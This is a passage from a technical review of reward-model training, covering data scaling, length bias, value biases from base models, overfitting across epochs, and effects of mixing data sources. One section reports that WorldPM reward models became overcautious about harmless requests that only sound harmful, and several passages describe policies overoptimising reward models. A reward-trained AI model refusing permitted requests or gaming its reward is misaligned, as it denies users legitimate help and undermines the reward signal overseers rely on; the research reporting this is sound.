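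The subjective losses levelled off quickly or rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the standards conflict, because their models favoured shorter and plainer answers as training continued, while many judges like longer ones. Subjective performance still didn't improve with more training after they adjusted for length and formatting, so the conflict involves more than those two factors. They don't identify the remaining cause.

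Part of the rise may come from wider score gaps, which can raise the loss without changing accuracy. As a model becomes more confident about StackExchange votes, its loss grows on pairs where other people voted the opposite way.

The best time to stop also depends on the test. The 72B model did best on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with a language model as judge, after 600,000 pairs, or 4% of the data. Its results on the subjective sets levelled off at around 3 million pairs, compared with 10 million for Arena Hard. The judge is told to value concise answers in Arena Hard but not in AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval scores without a correction for length closely followed the length of the chosen responses, which fell as training continued.

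### Longer answers first, shorter answers later

To see what the models learned first, Wang and colleagues split the StackExchange validation pairs by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter than the rejected one. When the chosen response was longer, accuracy was already 82% very early in training and stayed roughly level. When it was shorter, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly, again in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data, so most of the later improvement came from these pairs.

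The early model strongly favoured longer answers but also used some information about quality, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other. The gradient weights in the Bradley-Terry loss would produce this order of learning, because the chosen-longer pairs lose influence once the model fits them.

The researchers measured reliance on style with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For each pair, one variable records whether the model scores the first response higher, and the other records whether the first response is longer. If n₁₁ counts the pairs where both are true, n₀₀ those where neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those where only one is, then

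φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀))

A model that always prefers the longer response has φ = 1, and one whose preferences are unrelated to length has φ = 0. When the order of the two responses is random, the formula reduces to 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer response. Using the human labels instead of the model's preferences in the same formula shows how strongly the voters favoured longer responses.

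The two early accuracies imply a value of φ if the share of chosen-longer pairs is known. If that share is 60%, close to the 59.6% that *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found in its sample of StackExchange pairs, the labels have a φ of 0.20. The early model prefers the longer response in 82% of the chosen-longer pairs and 43% of the others, so at this share it prefers the longer response in 66% of all pairs and has a φ of 0.33. If accuracy rose to 73% on the chosen-shorter pairs and stayed at 82% on the chosen-longer pairs, the model's φ would fall to 0.20 and match the labels.

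Wang and colleagues found this trend in the actual runs. The correlation between the models' preferences and length tended to fall with more data and larger models, as did the correlation with the number of markdown markers (the symbols that produce headers, lists and bold text). Length mattered more than markdown to both voters and models. Throughout, the models' preferences correlated more strongly with style than the voters' did, which the researchers describe as over-reliance.

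Some over-reliance on length is unavoidable when a model can detect few other differences between the answers. If 60% of labels favour the longer response and the model can detect no other difference, it is most accurate when it always chooses the longer one, which gives a φ of 1, compared with 0.20 for the labels. A high φ early in training can therefore be a sensible use of weak evidence, and its later decline suggests that the model learned to use other evidence.

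In the length split, the first group may have been easier for reasons other than length itself. Longer answers often reflect more effort, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a model could do well on that group by recognising thorough answers rather than counting words. Votes for shorter answers may also be noisier, which would limit any model's accuracy on them. Separating these explanations requires retraining on data with changed answer lengths.

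### Tracking individual pairs

Singhal and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on a smaller scale. They trained Llama-7B reward models on three datasets: human-labelled answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical StackExchange answers ranked by votes, and synthetically labelled conversations (RLCD). They then removed pairs until longer and shorter responses were chosen equally often at each difference in length. They measured reliance on length by scoring eight responses to the same prompt and correlating the scores with the responses' lengths.

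| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy after balancing | Length correlation, before and after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| StackExchange | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length and left a model only slightly better than chance. Length had accounted for much of what the model learned, even though the labels favoured longer answers only modestly. On StackExchange, the balanced model stayed well above chance, so it had learned to recognise other qualities. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, so imbalance in the training labels was not its only cause.

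Adding deliberately mismatched pairs worked better. In these pairs, a rejected response to the right prompt was labelled as better than a chosen response to a different prompt. This reduced the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. A model can't order the added pairs correctly without using the prompt, though they were not designed to target length.

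Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap on each training pair. They trained for five epochs and left the first out of their record, so unlike the WorldPM curves, it describes pairs the model had already seen. Most gaps stayed near zero even after repeated exposure. Among pairs with large gaps, the chosen response was usually the longer one when the model was right and the shorter one when it was wrong.

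The researchers infer that reward models struggle to learn from most preference pairs and learn to favour longer responses from a small set of easy ones. The near-zero gaps fit this explanation, but they would also appear if many labels were nearly random, in which case a small gap would be correct. To test the role of the easy pairs, the researchers trained new models only on low-confidence pairs, about half the data. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and the correlation with length on WebGPT dropped only from 0.72 to 0.67. The easy pairs were therefore not the only source of the preference for length, at least on that dataset.

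The preference for longer responses carried over to policies trained with these reward models. On WebGPT, only 2% of the policy's gain in reward remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on StackExchange, where responses were already near the length limit.

These results seem more pessimistic than the WorldPM record, but they come from much less data. The largest dataset that Singhal and colleagues used had 100,000 pairs, about as many as WorldPM's training covered in its first ten steps. At that point the WorldPM models also relied heavily on length. The numbers of updates are not comparable, though, because Singhal and colleagues used batches of four and so updated their models thousands of times. The base models also differ, and newer ones may start out better at interpreting content.

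### Preferences present before training

A reward model's first checkpoint already reflects the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained two reward models on the same 77,000 pairs with identical settings, one starting from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B. Every 1,000 steps they saved a checkpoint and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

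The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was largest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without disappearing. The run lasted two epochs. At 16 pairs per step, the first epoch took about 4,800 steps, so nearly all of the narrowing happened before any pair was repeated.

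Only the base model differed between the runs, so this experiment supports a causal claim more directly than the WorldPM curves do. However, it measured only how the models ranked single words, which does not show whether either model ordered full responses more accurately.

A plateau within a run also doesn't show that more data would make no difference. In separate runs on another dataset, the gap between the two models shrank as the number of pairs increased, and most of it was gone at roughly 100,000 pairs. A third reward model, based on Qwen, still differed from the other two after training on that many.

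### Opposite movements behind one curve

Few published records plot a reward model's accuracy on each task against training steps. Recent work on single-pass training more often compares finished models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports average scores for models trained on individual public datasets and on all of them combined. None matched the model trained on the developers' own curated mixture, and the developers conclude that adding more pairs is not enough to improve performance. Wang and colleagues' logarithmic curve is based on data from one source of fairly consistent quality, so it does not predict the effect of adding pairs from other sources.

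*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the amount of data more systematically, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and trains models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for one pass. It measures the quality of responses selected with the reward model, not accuracy on separate tasks. An existing reward model supplied all the preferences, so the data contain no conflict between judges. "One pass" here means only that the model never sees the same pair twice. Each prompt appears in 300 different pairs, so the model has many chances to learn the features of a particular prompt.

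WorldPM still has the most detailed breakdown, and its safety results show that an average can hide different trends. On one set of harmful requests and responses, the test loss fell throughout training for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. On its own, the rise suggests that the largest model was getting worse at safety. A different test separates harmful requests from those that only sound harmful, such as a question about weapons in a video game. On that test, the loss on harmful requests fell and then levelled off, while the loss on harmless ones rose late in training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models remained good at recognising real harm but became too cautious about harmless requests.

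HelpSteer2, the dataset with expert annotations, shows a similar split by criterion. Its annotators rated responses separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Results for the first three moved closely together during training. The loss rose for complexity and verbosity, both closely tied to length, as the models' preference for longer responses weakened. That change is an improvement for someone who wants concise answers but a decline for someone who treats verbosity as a quality to reward.

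A curve can also fluctuate because of how researchers built the test. Wang and colleagues noticed unusually volatile results on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems with correct and incorrect solutions from four language models. In Claude 3 Haiku's solutions, correctness and length had a correlation of −0.62. If the order of the responses was random, the shorter solution was correct in about 81% of those pairs. A reward model could gain accuracy there by relying less on length, without getting any better at judging code. The researchers removed Claude 3 Haiku's solutions from the test. They could not have seen from the overall programming accuracy alone that one of the four models' solutions were affecting the curve through length.

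## Training records when the data are repeated

Developers usually train reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training pairs while getting worse on held-out ones. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues tried to use one network as both reward model and policy. They gave up partly because the reward model seemed to need many epochs on its much smaller dataset, and it overfitted. The best-known evidence comes from the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of instruction-following models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that repetition could cause overfitting even within a single epoch.

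### Repetition inside one epoch

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each response appears in K − 1 of them. Four responses give 6 pairs, with each response in 3, while nine responses give 36 pairs, with each response in 8.

When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single epoch. If a prompt had nine responses, the model trained on each response up to eight times, at points scattered through the epoch. The results of those pairs were also closely related because they came from one ranking. The top response wins all eight of its pairs, so a model that had memorised it after the first few could predict the rest without learning anything general about quality. If the labeller had ranked a poor response first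 by mistake, all eight pairs would reinforce the error.

Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and the loss averages over the 36 pairs, so they all contribute to a single weight update. Training doesn't return to that prompt. The model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy and loss on held-out data improved considerably.

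Repetition is the likely cause, because the comparisons stayed the same. But the new grouping also changed the number of updates and the weight of each prompt. In the shuffled data, a prompt with nine responses had six times as many pairs as one with four, whereas averaging gave both prompts equal weight.

Ouyang and colleagues also split their data by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. If they had split the shuffled pairs at random, pairs from one ranking would have ended up in both sets, and memorised responses would have raised test accuracy.

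### Cohere's two-stage recipe

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model for businesses, contains the strongest warning about a second epoch. Cohere found that its reward models memorised heavily and suffered a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass over the same data. Its account of the collapse gives neither the size of the drop nor the learning rate.

Cohere therefore trains its Bradley-Terry reward model in two stages on different data:

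| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 4 million samples of lower quality | About 350,000 samples of high quality |
| Source of labels | An ensemble (group) of reward models | Strength of human preferences, ensembles of models, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first stage lasts one epoch. Cohere moved samples from the second stage to the first when an ensemble's labels contradicted the human annotations. This keeps some of the least reliable labels away from the end of training.

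Both stages use soft labels, which give a target probability instead of a definite winner. As with split labels, the best score gap is the log-odds of that probability. Cohere sets the target to 0.999 for its most reliable pairs, for a best gap of log(0.999/0.001) = 6.9, and to 0.5 for reliable ties, for a best gap of zero. An ordinary label of 1 has no finite best gap, so repeated training would keep widening the gap. In practice, the 0.999 label has little effect until the gap is large. At a gap of 3, the slope of the loss is 0.046, compared with 0.047 for a label of 1.

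The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench. Cohere doesn't compare it with a model trained in one stage, so the score doesn't show how much the recipe contributed.

### Rare comparisons and Iterative Data Smoothing

Too few comparisons of some responses can also cause overfitting. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, illustrate this with three responses whose true strengths are 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response 1 should beat either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring response 3. If it does, raising response 3's score further above response 1's always lowers the training loss, so the gap can grow without limit.

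Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-response problem in which fully minimising the training loss has at least a 9% chance of giving an arbitrarily large expected loss on new data. In their construction, each comparison has a 1/n chance of involving response 3. The chance that exactly one does is at least 36%, and the chance that response 3 wins that comparison is more than 26%. Multiplying these lower bounds gives just over 9%.

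The theorem describes what happens if training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Before then, one rare pair makes little difference. With 1,000 comparisons, a five-point gap in the wrong direction on that pair adds only about 0.003 to the expected loss. The problem is more serious when most pairs are rare, as they are in real preference data.

A second theorem suggests why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, then after one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, response 1 would typically win about 731 of its comparisons with response 2 and lose 269, a net of 462. Its single comparison with response 3 can change that total by only one, so response 1 ranks first even if that label is wrong. The scores are still inaccurate, since response 3 scores well above response 2 even though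 they are equally strong. An actual epoch consists of many small steps, so the theorem is only a rough guide.

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to keep training without fitting every label so closely. After each epoch, they replace each label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(Δ)

In their language model experiments, β is 0.7. Suppose a pair has a label of 1, meaning that the first response won, but the model has learned from similar pairs to score the second response higher. With invented score gaps, the label changes as follows:

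| | Score gap Δ | σ(Δ) | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.49 |
| After epoch 2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.23 = 0.31 |

The size of the slope of the loss is the difference between σ(Δ) and the label. At the start of the second epoch, it is 0.22 with the updated label and 0.73 with the original. By the start of the third, it is 0.08 instead of 0.77. A label that contradicts the general pattern therefore loses most of its influence, whereas under ordinary training such labels come to dominate the updates. This helps if the label is an error, but the method also suppresses labels that reflect a legitimate minority criterion, which is a serious drawback with mixed data.

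In theory, the method learns accurate gaps for pairs with many comparisons and leaves the gaps for rare pairs near zero. Zhu and colleagues' analysis simplifies the method by using one shared label for all comparisons of the same two responses. Training that version for long enough would shrink every gap to zero, so the guarantee holds only if training stops before the labels have moved far. It doesn't apply to their language model experiments, where β is 0.7 and most of each label's weight shifts to the model's prediction after one epoch.

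In their first experiment, Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, using only one random seed. Ordinary training overfitted, while the loss with smoothing fell and then levelled off.

They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A reward model with 6 billion parameters relabelled the pairs according to its Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the noise was random variation around one set of scores. The models began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing the held-out loss kept falling. The researchers also found that restoring the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch helped, which may account for some of the improvement.

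The smoothed reward model also led to better policies. For both methods, Zhu and colleagues used the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the ordinary reward model had not yet overfitted badly. Its policy still showed overoptimisation within a few thousand steps, as measured by the 6-billion-parameter model, while the policy trained with the smoothed reward model kept improving. On a second dataset, of summaries, repeated training reduced reward model accuracy much less than on HH-RLHF, but the policies still differed substantially.

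### Two epochs in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues challenge the one-epoch rule. They trained about 120 reward models to study what affects performance on RewardBench 2, and eight of the best eighteen were trained for two epochs. They note that several recent developers had also used more than one epoch without publishing the experiments behind that choice.

Their initial tests included three epochs and several learning rates. Most started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model already trained to follow instructions, and used the Tulu preference mix of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Others started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct or used the Skywork mix of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The figures are average scores on RewardBench 2.

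| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu model, Tulu mix | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu model, Tulu mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu model, Tulu mix | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu model, Skywork mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen model, Tulu mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped in four of the five settings, but the two smallest gains could be due to chance. Where Malik and colleagues list two models trained with the same settings, the models' scores differ by about a point. A third epoch gave no clear benefit, so the researchers dropped it from their remaining experiments.

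Eight of the eighteen models used two epochs, which suggests that a second epoch often does no harm, but not that it is generally better. Each model is the best run for its combination of base model and training data, chosen across different settings and random seeds. If one and two epochs worked equally well and the researchers had tried both equally often, about nine of the eighteen would have used two.

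Choosing the best run may also have exaggerated some gains in the table. The 63.5 and 66.7 scores are the best results for their combinations of base model and data. If Malik and colleagues used more seeds for those two settings than for the one-epoch settings, the two settings had more chances of a high score.

### Why the results differ

Learning rate is the best-supported explanation. In Malik and colleagues' tests on the Tulu model and mix, a second epoch raised the score by about 3 points at each of the two lower rates but lowered it by 2.7 points at the highest. Two epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ gave almost the same score as one at 3 × 10⁻⁶, which suggests that a single epoch at the lowest rate had not trained the model enough.

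Cohere's peak learning rate in its first stage was twice the highest rate in these tests, so it may have contributed to the collapse. This is only a conjecture, because Cohere doesn't link the collapse to a particular rate and larger batches often allow higher rates. Learning rate also doesn't explain all the differences between studies. Singhal and colleagues used the same rate as Zhu and colleagues, 1 × 10⁻⁵, and found no significant fall in held-out accuracy even after five epochs, though with much smaller batches and different data. When they used held-out accuracy to decide when to stop, training usually lasted one or two epochs.

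Dataset size does not explain the pattern. If overfitting came mainly from having too little data, Cohere should have had less trouble than Singhal and colleagues, whose largest training set had 100,000 pairs. Size could still matter when other things are equal, but none of these studies varied both size and epochs while holding everything else fixed.

The InstructGPT results are evidence that repeated responses can cause overfitting within one epoch. Repeated responses may also have contributed to the collapse Cohere reported. Cohere's annotators rated two responses and often wrote an improved version of the better one. Three responses with different ratings can form three pairs, with each response in two of them, so some responses may have appeared more than once in the first epoch. A second epoch would have doubled the number of times each one appeared. Cohere does not report testing this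 explanation.

Label noise can also make repetition harmful. Zhu and colleagues observed overfitting even when one model supplied all the labels, so the problem can occur without conflicting human criteria. The Tulu labels came from a single judge, GPT-4o, and may have been more consistent than the human rankings used for InstructGPT, where labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Greater consistency could make a second epoch safer, but testing this would require training on the same pairs with different amounts of noise and numbers of epochs.

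### Loss, accuracy and the choice of checkpoint

Some of the disagreement may come from whether researchers measure held-out loss or accuracy. Each further pass over the data widens the score gaps on training pairs that the model already orders correctly. Because the network uses the same weights for all pairs, the gaps on held-out pairs can widen too, including on pairs it orders incorrectly. This can raise the held-out loss while accuracy stays the same.

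The checkpoint with the lowest loss is also not always the most accurate. Suppose a test set has two pairs. A checkpoint with gaps of 2 and −0.1 has an average loss of 0.44 and an accuracy of 50%. A checkpoint with gaps of 0.1 on both pairs has a higher loss, 0.64, but an accuracy of 100%.

A developer can rescale the scores to check whether a rise in loss comes only from wider gaps between them. The developer would choose the best scaling factor for each checkpoint on one set of held-out pairs and compare the losses on another. If the loss is still higher after rescaling, the model's ordering has probably become worse, perhaps because it has memorised individual labels. Zhu and colleagues found this kind of damage on HH-RLHF, where accuracy fell and loss rose.

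The choice also depends on how the reward model will be used. The scale of the scores does not affect best-of-N sampling, but in reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the starting model, tripling every score has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third. A developer who switches to a later checkpoint with wider gaps between scores, without rescaling them, would therefore also let the policy move further from its starting point.

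Neither loss nor accuracy reliably identifies the best checkpoint for training a policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained reward models with 44 million parameters for five epochs. The models' validation losses differed slightly, but the differences did not predict which models would lead to overoptimisation. The model with the highest loss did not lead to it, while some with lower losses did.

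Malik and colleagues found that the effect of extra epochs depended on how they used the reward model. At their highest learning rate, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the RewardBench 2 score by almost six points. The average benchmark score for best-of-N sampling fell from 51.5 to 48.0, but the average for policies trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 60.7 to 60.2.

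## Controlled experiments on mixing tasks and sources

Researchers can test the effect of a mixture by training several reward models that differ only in their data and evaluating each one on every task. Some experiments keep all the pairs for one task and add pairs for others, so the total grows. Other experiments vary the proportions. Adding pairs tends to favour the mixture, because the model trains on more data and usually gets more updates. If accuracy on the original task falls anyway, the added pairs probably interfered with it. A gain is harder to interpret, because adding more pairs for the original task might have helped just as much.

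Training a model on one task and testing it on another also helps show how the two sets of labels are related. If accuracy is above chance, the labels share some standard of judgement. Accuracy near chance suggests that nothing the model learned on the first task applies to the second. If accuracy is well below chance, the labels tend to reward opposite qualities.

### Similar designs with opposite results

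In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) trained reward models on every combination of three tasks: roleplay, chitchat and text creation. The base model was Qwen-1.8B-Chat, and over 98% of the data were in Chinese. The full dataset has 4,150 roleplay, 3,315 chitchat and 6,498 text creation examples.

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Chitchat | 52.4% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
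| Text creation | 50.8% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| Roleplay and chitchat | 54.2% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Chitchat and text creation | 51.7% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

Adding the other two tasks lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on roleplay, 2.8 on chitchat and 3.3 on text creation. The models had started close to the 50% expected from guessing, so these losses removed 70% of their original advantage over chance on roleplay, 65% on chitchat and 41% on text creation.

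Sampling error could explain any one of these drops. On 400 test pairs, for example, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The overall pattern is more convincing, because on each task accuracy was highest with that task alone, lower when Quan added one other task, and lowest with all three. If mixing had no effect and the results were independent, this order would appear for a given task one time in 12, and for all three tasks one time in 1,728. But the results aren't fully independent, because each model was tested on all three tasks. A single bad run of the three-task model could have put it last on every task, so the experiment needs repeating with other random seeds.

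The models trained on a single task scored between 49.8% and 52.4% on the other two tasks. Training on one task therefore barely helped with the others, but the tasks' labels didn't conflict either. If the accuracy losses are real, tasks can interfere with one another even when their criteria don't conflict. When a small model learns from a few thousand noisy pairs, updates for unrelated tasks may add more noise to the weights it uses for all of them.

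The model also memorised a good deal of its training data. In a separate roleplay run, accuracy rose quickly on the training pairs but levelled off at about 56% on the test pairs. Noisy labels did not cause this plateau, because Quan later reached 68% by combining experts trained on separate qualities. Text creation had the most data and kept the largest share of its advantage. This would be expected if tasks competed for influence according to how much data they had, but three tasks are too few to establish that.

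In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a similar design and got the opposite result. Their reward model compares a chart, table or vector drawing with a copy that a policy has produced by writing code, and lists the differences and how serious each one is. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct separately on 104,000 chart, 125,000 table and 111,000 drawing examples, and on all three sets combined.

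They then compared each model's list with annotations that expert reviewers had checked. The results below are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the real differences and reports few false ones. F1 has no 50% chance level, so these scores are not comparable with pairwise accuracy.

| Training data | Charts | Tables | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
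| Charts | 40.1 | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| Tables | 17.1 | 53.6 | 14.1 |
| Drawings | 16.4 | 11.4 | 26.4 |
| All three | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 |

The mixed reward model matched the chart specialist on charts and beat the table and drawing specialists by 2 to 3 F1 points. Each specialist also improved on tasks it had not trained on, though some of that improvement may come from learning the format of the list. The test has only 298 tables and 442 drawings, so the mixed model's F1 gains could be partly luck. But the correlation between predicted and annotated severity also rose on all three tasks, from 0.58 to 0.61 on charts, 0.69 to 0.75 on tables and 0.57 to 0.60 on drawings. When the researchers used the reward models to train a policy to transcribe tables, the average score rose by 2.7 points with the mixed model and by 1.8 with the table specialist.

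Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to errors that the tasks share, such as misread text in both charts and tables. All three tasks also use the same criterion, whether the copy matches the original. But other differences from Quan's study could matter as much. The model had over four times as many parameters and at least fifteen times as much data per task. Its training examples also described each error, which gives a model far more information than a label showing which of two responses was preferred.

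### Many topics from one forum

Wang and colleagues compared topics and sources when they chose the data for WorldPM. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and also trained models on separate sections of StackExchange.

| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Verifiable answers | Votes by chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
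| Its mathematics section | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Its main programming section | 83.3 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Its other sections | 85.7 | 72.3 | 76.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

(RMB and RM-Bench are general tests of reward models, like RewardBench.)

The choice of forum mattered much more than the choice of topic. The StackExchange model beat the Reddit model by 17 points on RMB and the Quora model by 15 on RewardBench, whereas models trained on different sections of StackExchange differed by at most 2.7 points on any test. A model trained only on mathematics questions judged general conversation about as well as one trained on the whole site, and had no advantage on questions with verifiable answers, even though these include mathematics.

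StackExchange as a whole is a mixture of these sections, and its scores are within 2.5 points of each section's on every test. Combining the topics therefore had little effect. Increasing the share of rare programming topics also made little difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences do not depend on the subject, and that members of one forum judge answers consistently across topics. Their results support the second claim better than the first, since the three forums produced such different models. The results also don't show the effect of combining StackExchange and Reddit data, because each model used data from a single forum.

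Label noise probably explains part of the difference between forums. When the researchers removed pairs that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters, the Quora model improved on every benchmark, while the StackExchange model improved noticeably only on verifiable answers. However, the reward model used as a filter has its own biases, and some of the gain may come from keeping the pairs that match them.

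The difference in votes between the two answers was a less useful guide to quality. Models trained on pairs separated by one or two votes scored about as well on most tests as models trained on pairs separated by more than ten. The models trained on the closer pairs scored about 5 points lower on RewardBench but 4 points higher on RM-Bench.

### Combining two sources with different strengths

Malik and colleagues trained models on the Tulu mix of 270,000 pairs, on the Skywork mix of 80,000, and on both together. These are the RewardBench 2 results for reward models based on Tulu 3 8B SFT:

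| Test | Questions | Tulu | Skywork | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 |
| Focus | 495 | 71.3 | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Safety | 450 | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Ties | 102 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Average | | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |

Random guessing would give 25% on every test except Ties, which has its own scoring rule. The factuality questions pair one accurate response with three that contain errors, and the focus questions pair one relevant response with three that fail to address the request.

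On factuality, the combined model scored only 1 point below the Tulu model, while the Skywork model scored 11 points below it. On focus, the combined model scored 4.8 points below the Skywork model but 17.6 points above the Tulu model. Its average was higher because it had neither model's main weakness.

Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Combining the sources gave the best average every time, beating the better single source by 1.5 to 8.8 points. But it caused a small, regular loss on the tasks where Skywork was strongest. Skywork alone was better on focus for all five base models, by 1.5 to 4.8 points, and on safety for four of them. There was no similarly regular loss on factuality, where the combined data beat Tulu alone for three of the five.

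The 8.8-point gain was for a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. About 5.3 points of the gain came from Ties, the small set of questions with several right answers, where the model's score rose from 56.0 with Skywork to 87.6 with both sources.

The combined set is also larger than either source. Malik and colleagues found that training on only part of either source reduced performance, so some of the gain may come from the extra pairs. The number of pairs can't be the only factor, because Skywork has less than a third as many pairs as Tulu but beat it on average for all five base models. A mixture of 40,000 pairs from each source would allow a fairer comparison with Skywork alone.

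As before, each score is the best of a combination's runs, which favours combinations with more runs. The best run on Tulu alone may also have used a different learning rate from the best run on both sources. Scores on the smaller subsets are less certain. On mathematics, the model trained on both sources scored 4.4 points below the model trained on Tulu alone, a difference of about eight questions, which is weak evidence of interference. The base model matters more on that subset. Qwen-based models scored 71.6 on mathematics whether trained on Skywork alone or on both sources, ahead of the best 70-billion-parameter model in the comparison.

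The tests may also exaggerate how well the sources complement each other. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and also judged which responses in the factuality test were accurate. The researchers kept a question only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, but a model trained on GPT-4o's labels could still benefit from sharing GPT-4o's judgements. The Skywork developers selected data to produce high scores on existing benchmarks, and the focus test is modelled on part of one of them.

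Even so, the results fit the theory that a new source improves generalisation because its responses vary in a quality that hardly varied in the old data. This would be easy to test directly by measuring how often responses in each source are off-topic or contain a factual error.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* selects data on a much larger scale. It collected 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them, using human annotation to guide language-model judges that could check data at that scale. It trained eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

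Better data can evidently make up for a forty-fold difference in model size. But 26 million pairs is about 74 times as many as Malik and colleagues had in their combined set, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to curation and how much to quantity. Separating the two would require keeping the number of pairs fixed and varying only the curation.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai and colleagues mixed preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Models trained mainly on one criterion scored much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of labels favoured opposite responses. For example, an annotator judging harmlessness may prefer a refusal that an annotator judging helpfulness would reject.

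Models trained on both datasets still learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did better on both criteria at once and were much less sensitive to the proportions of the two datasets. Bai and colleagues also added summary comparisons to the mixture and found no loss of accuracy on summarisation or the original data.

In this dataset, the type of prompt usually indicates which criterion applies, and the direction of the conversation provides a second clue. Annotators seeking help chose the better response at each turn, while those trying to provoke the assistant chose the more harmful one. Helpful conversations therefore tended to improve, while the others got worse.

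A reward model could identify the criterion from the quality of the earlier replies as well as from the request itself. A harmful request at the start of a conversation has no earlier replies, so accuracy on this dataset might overstate how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request.

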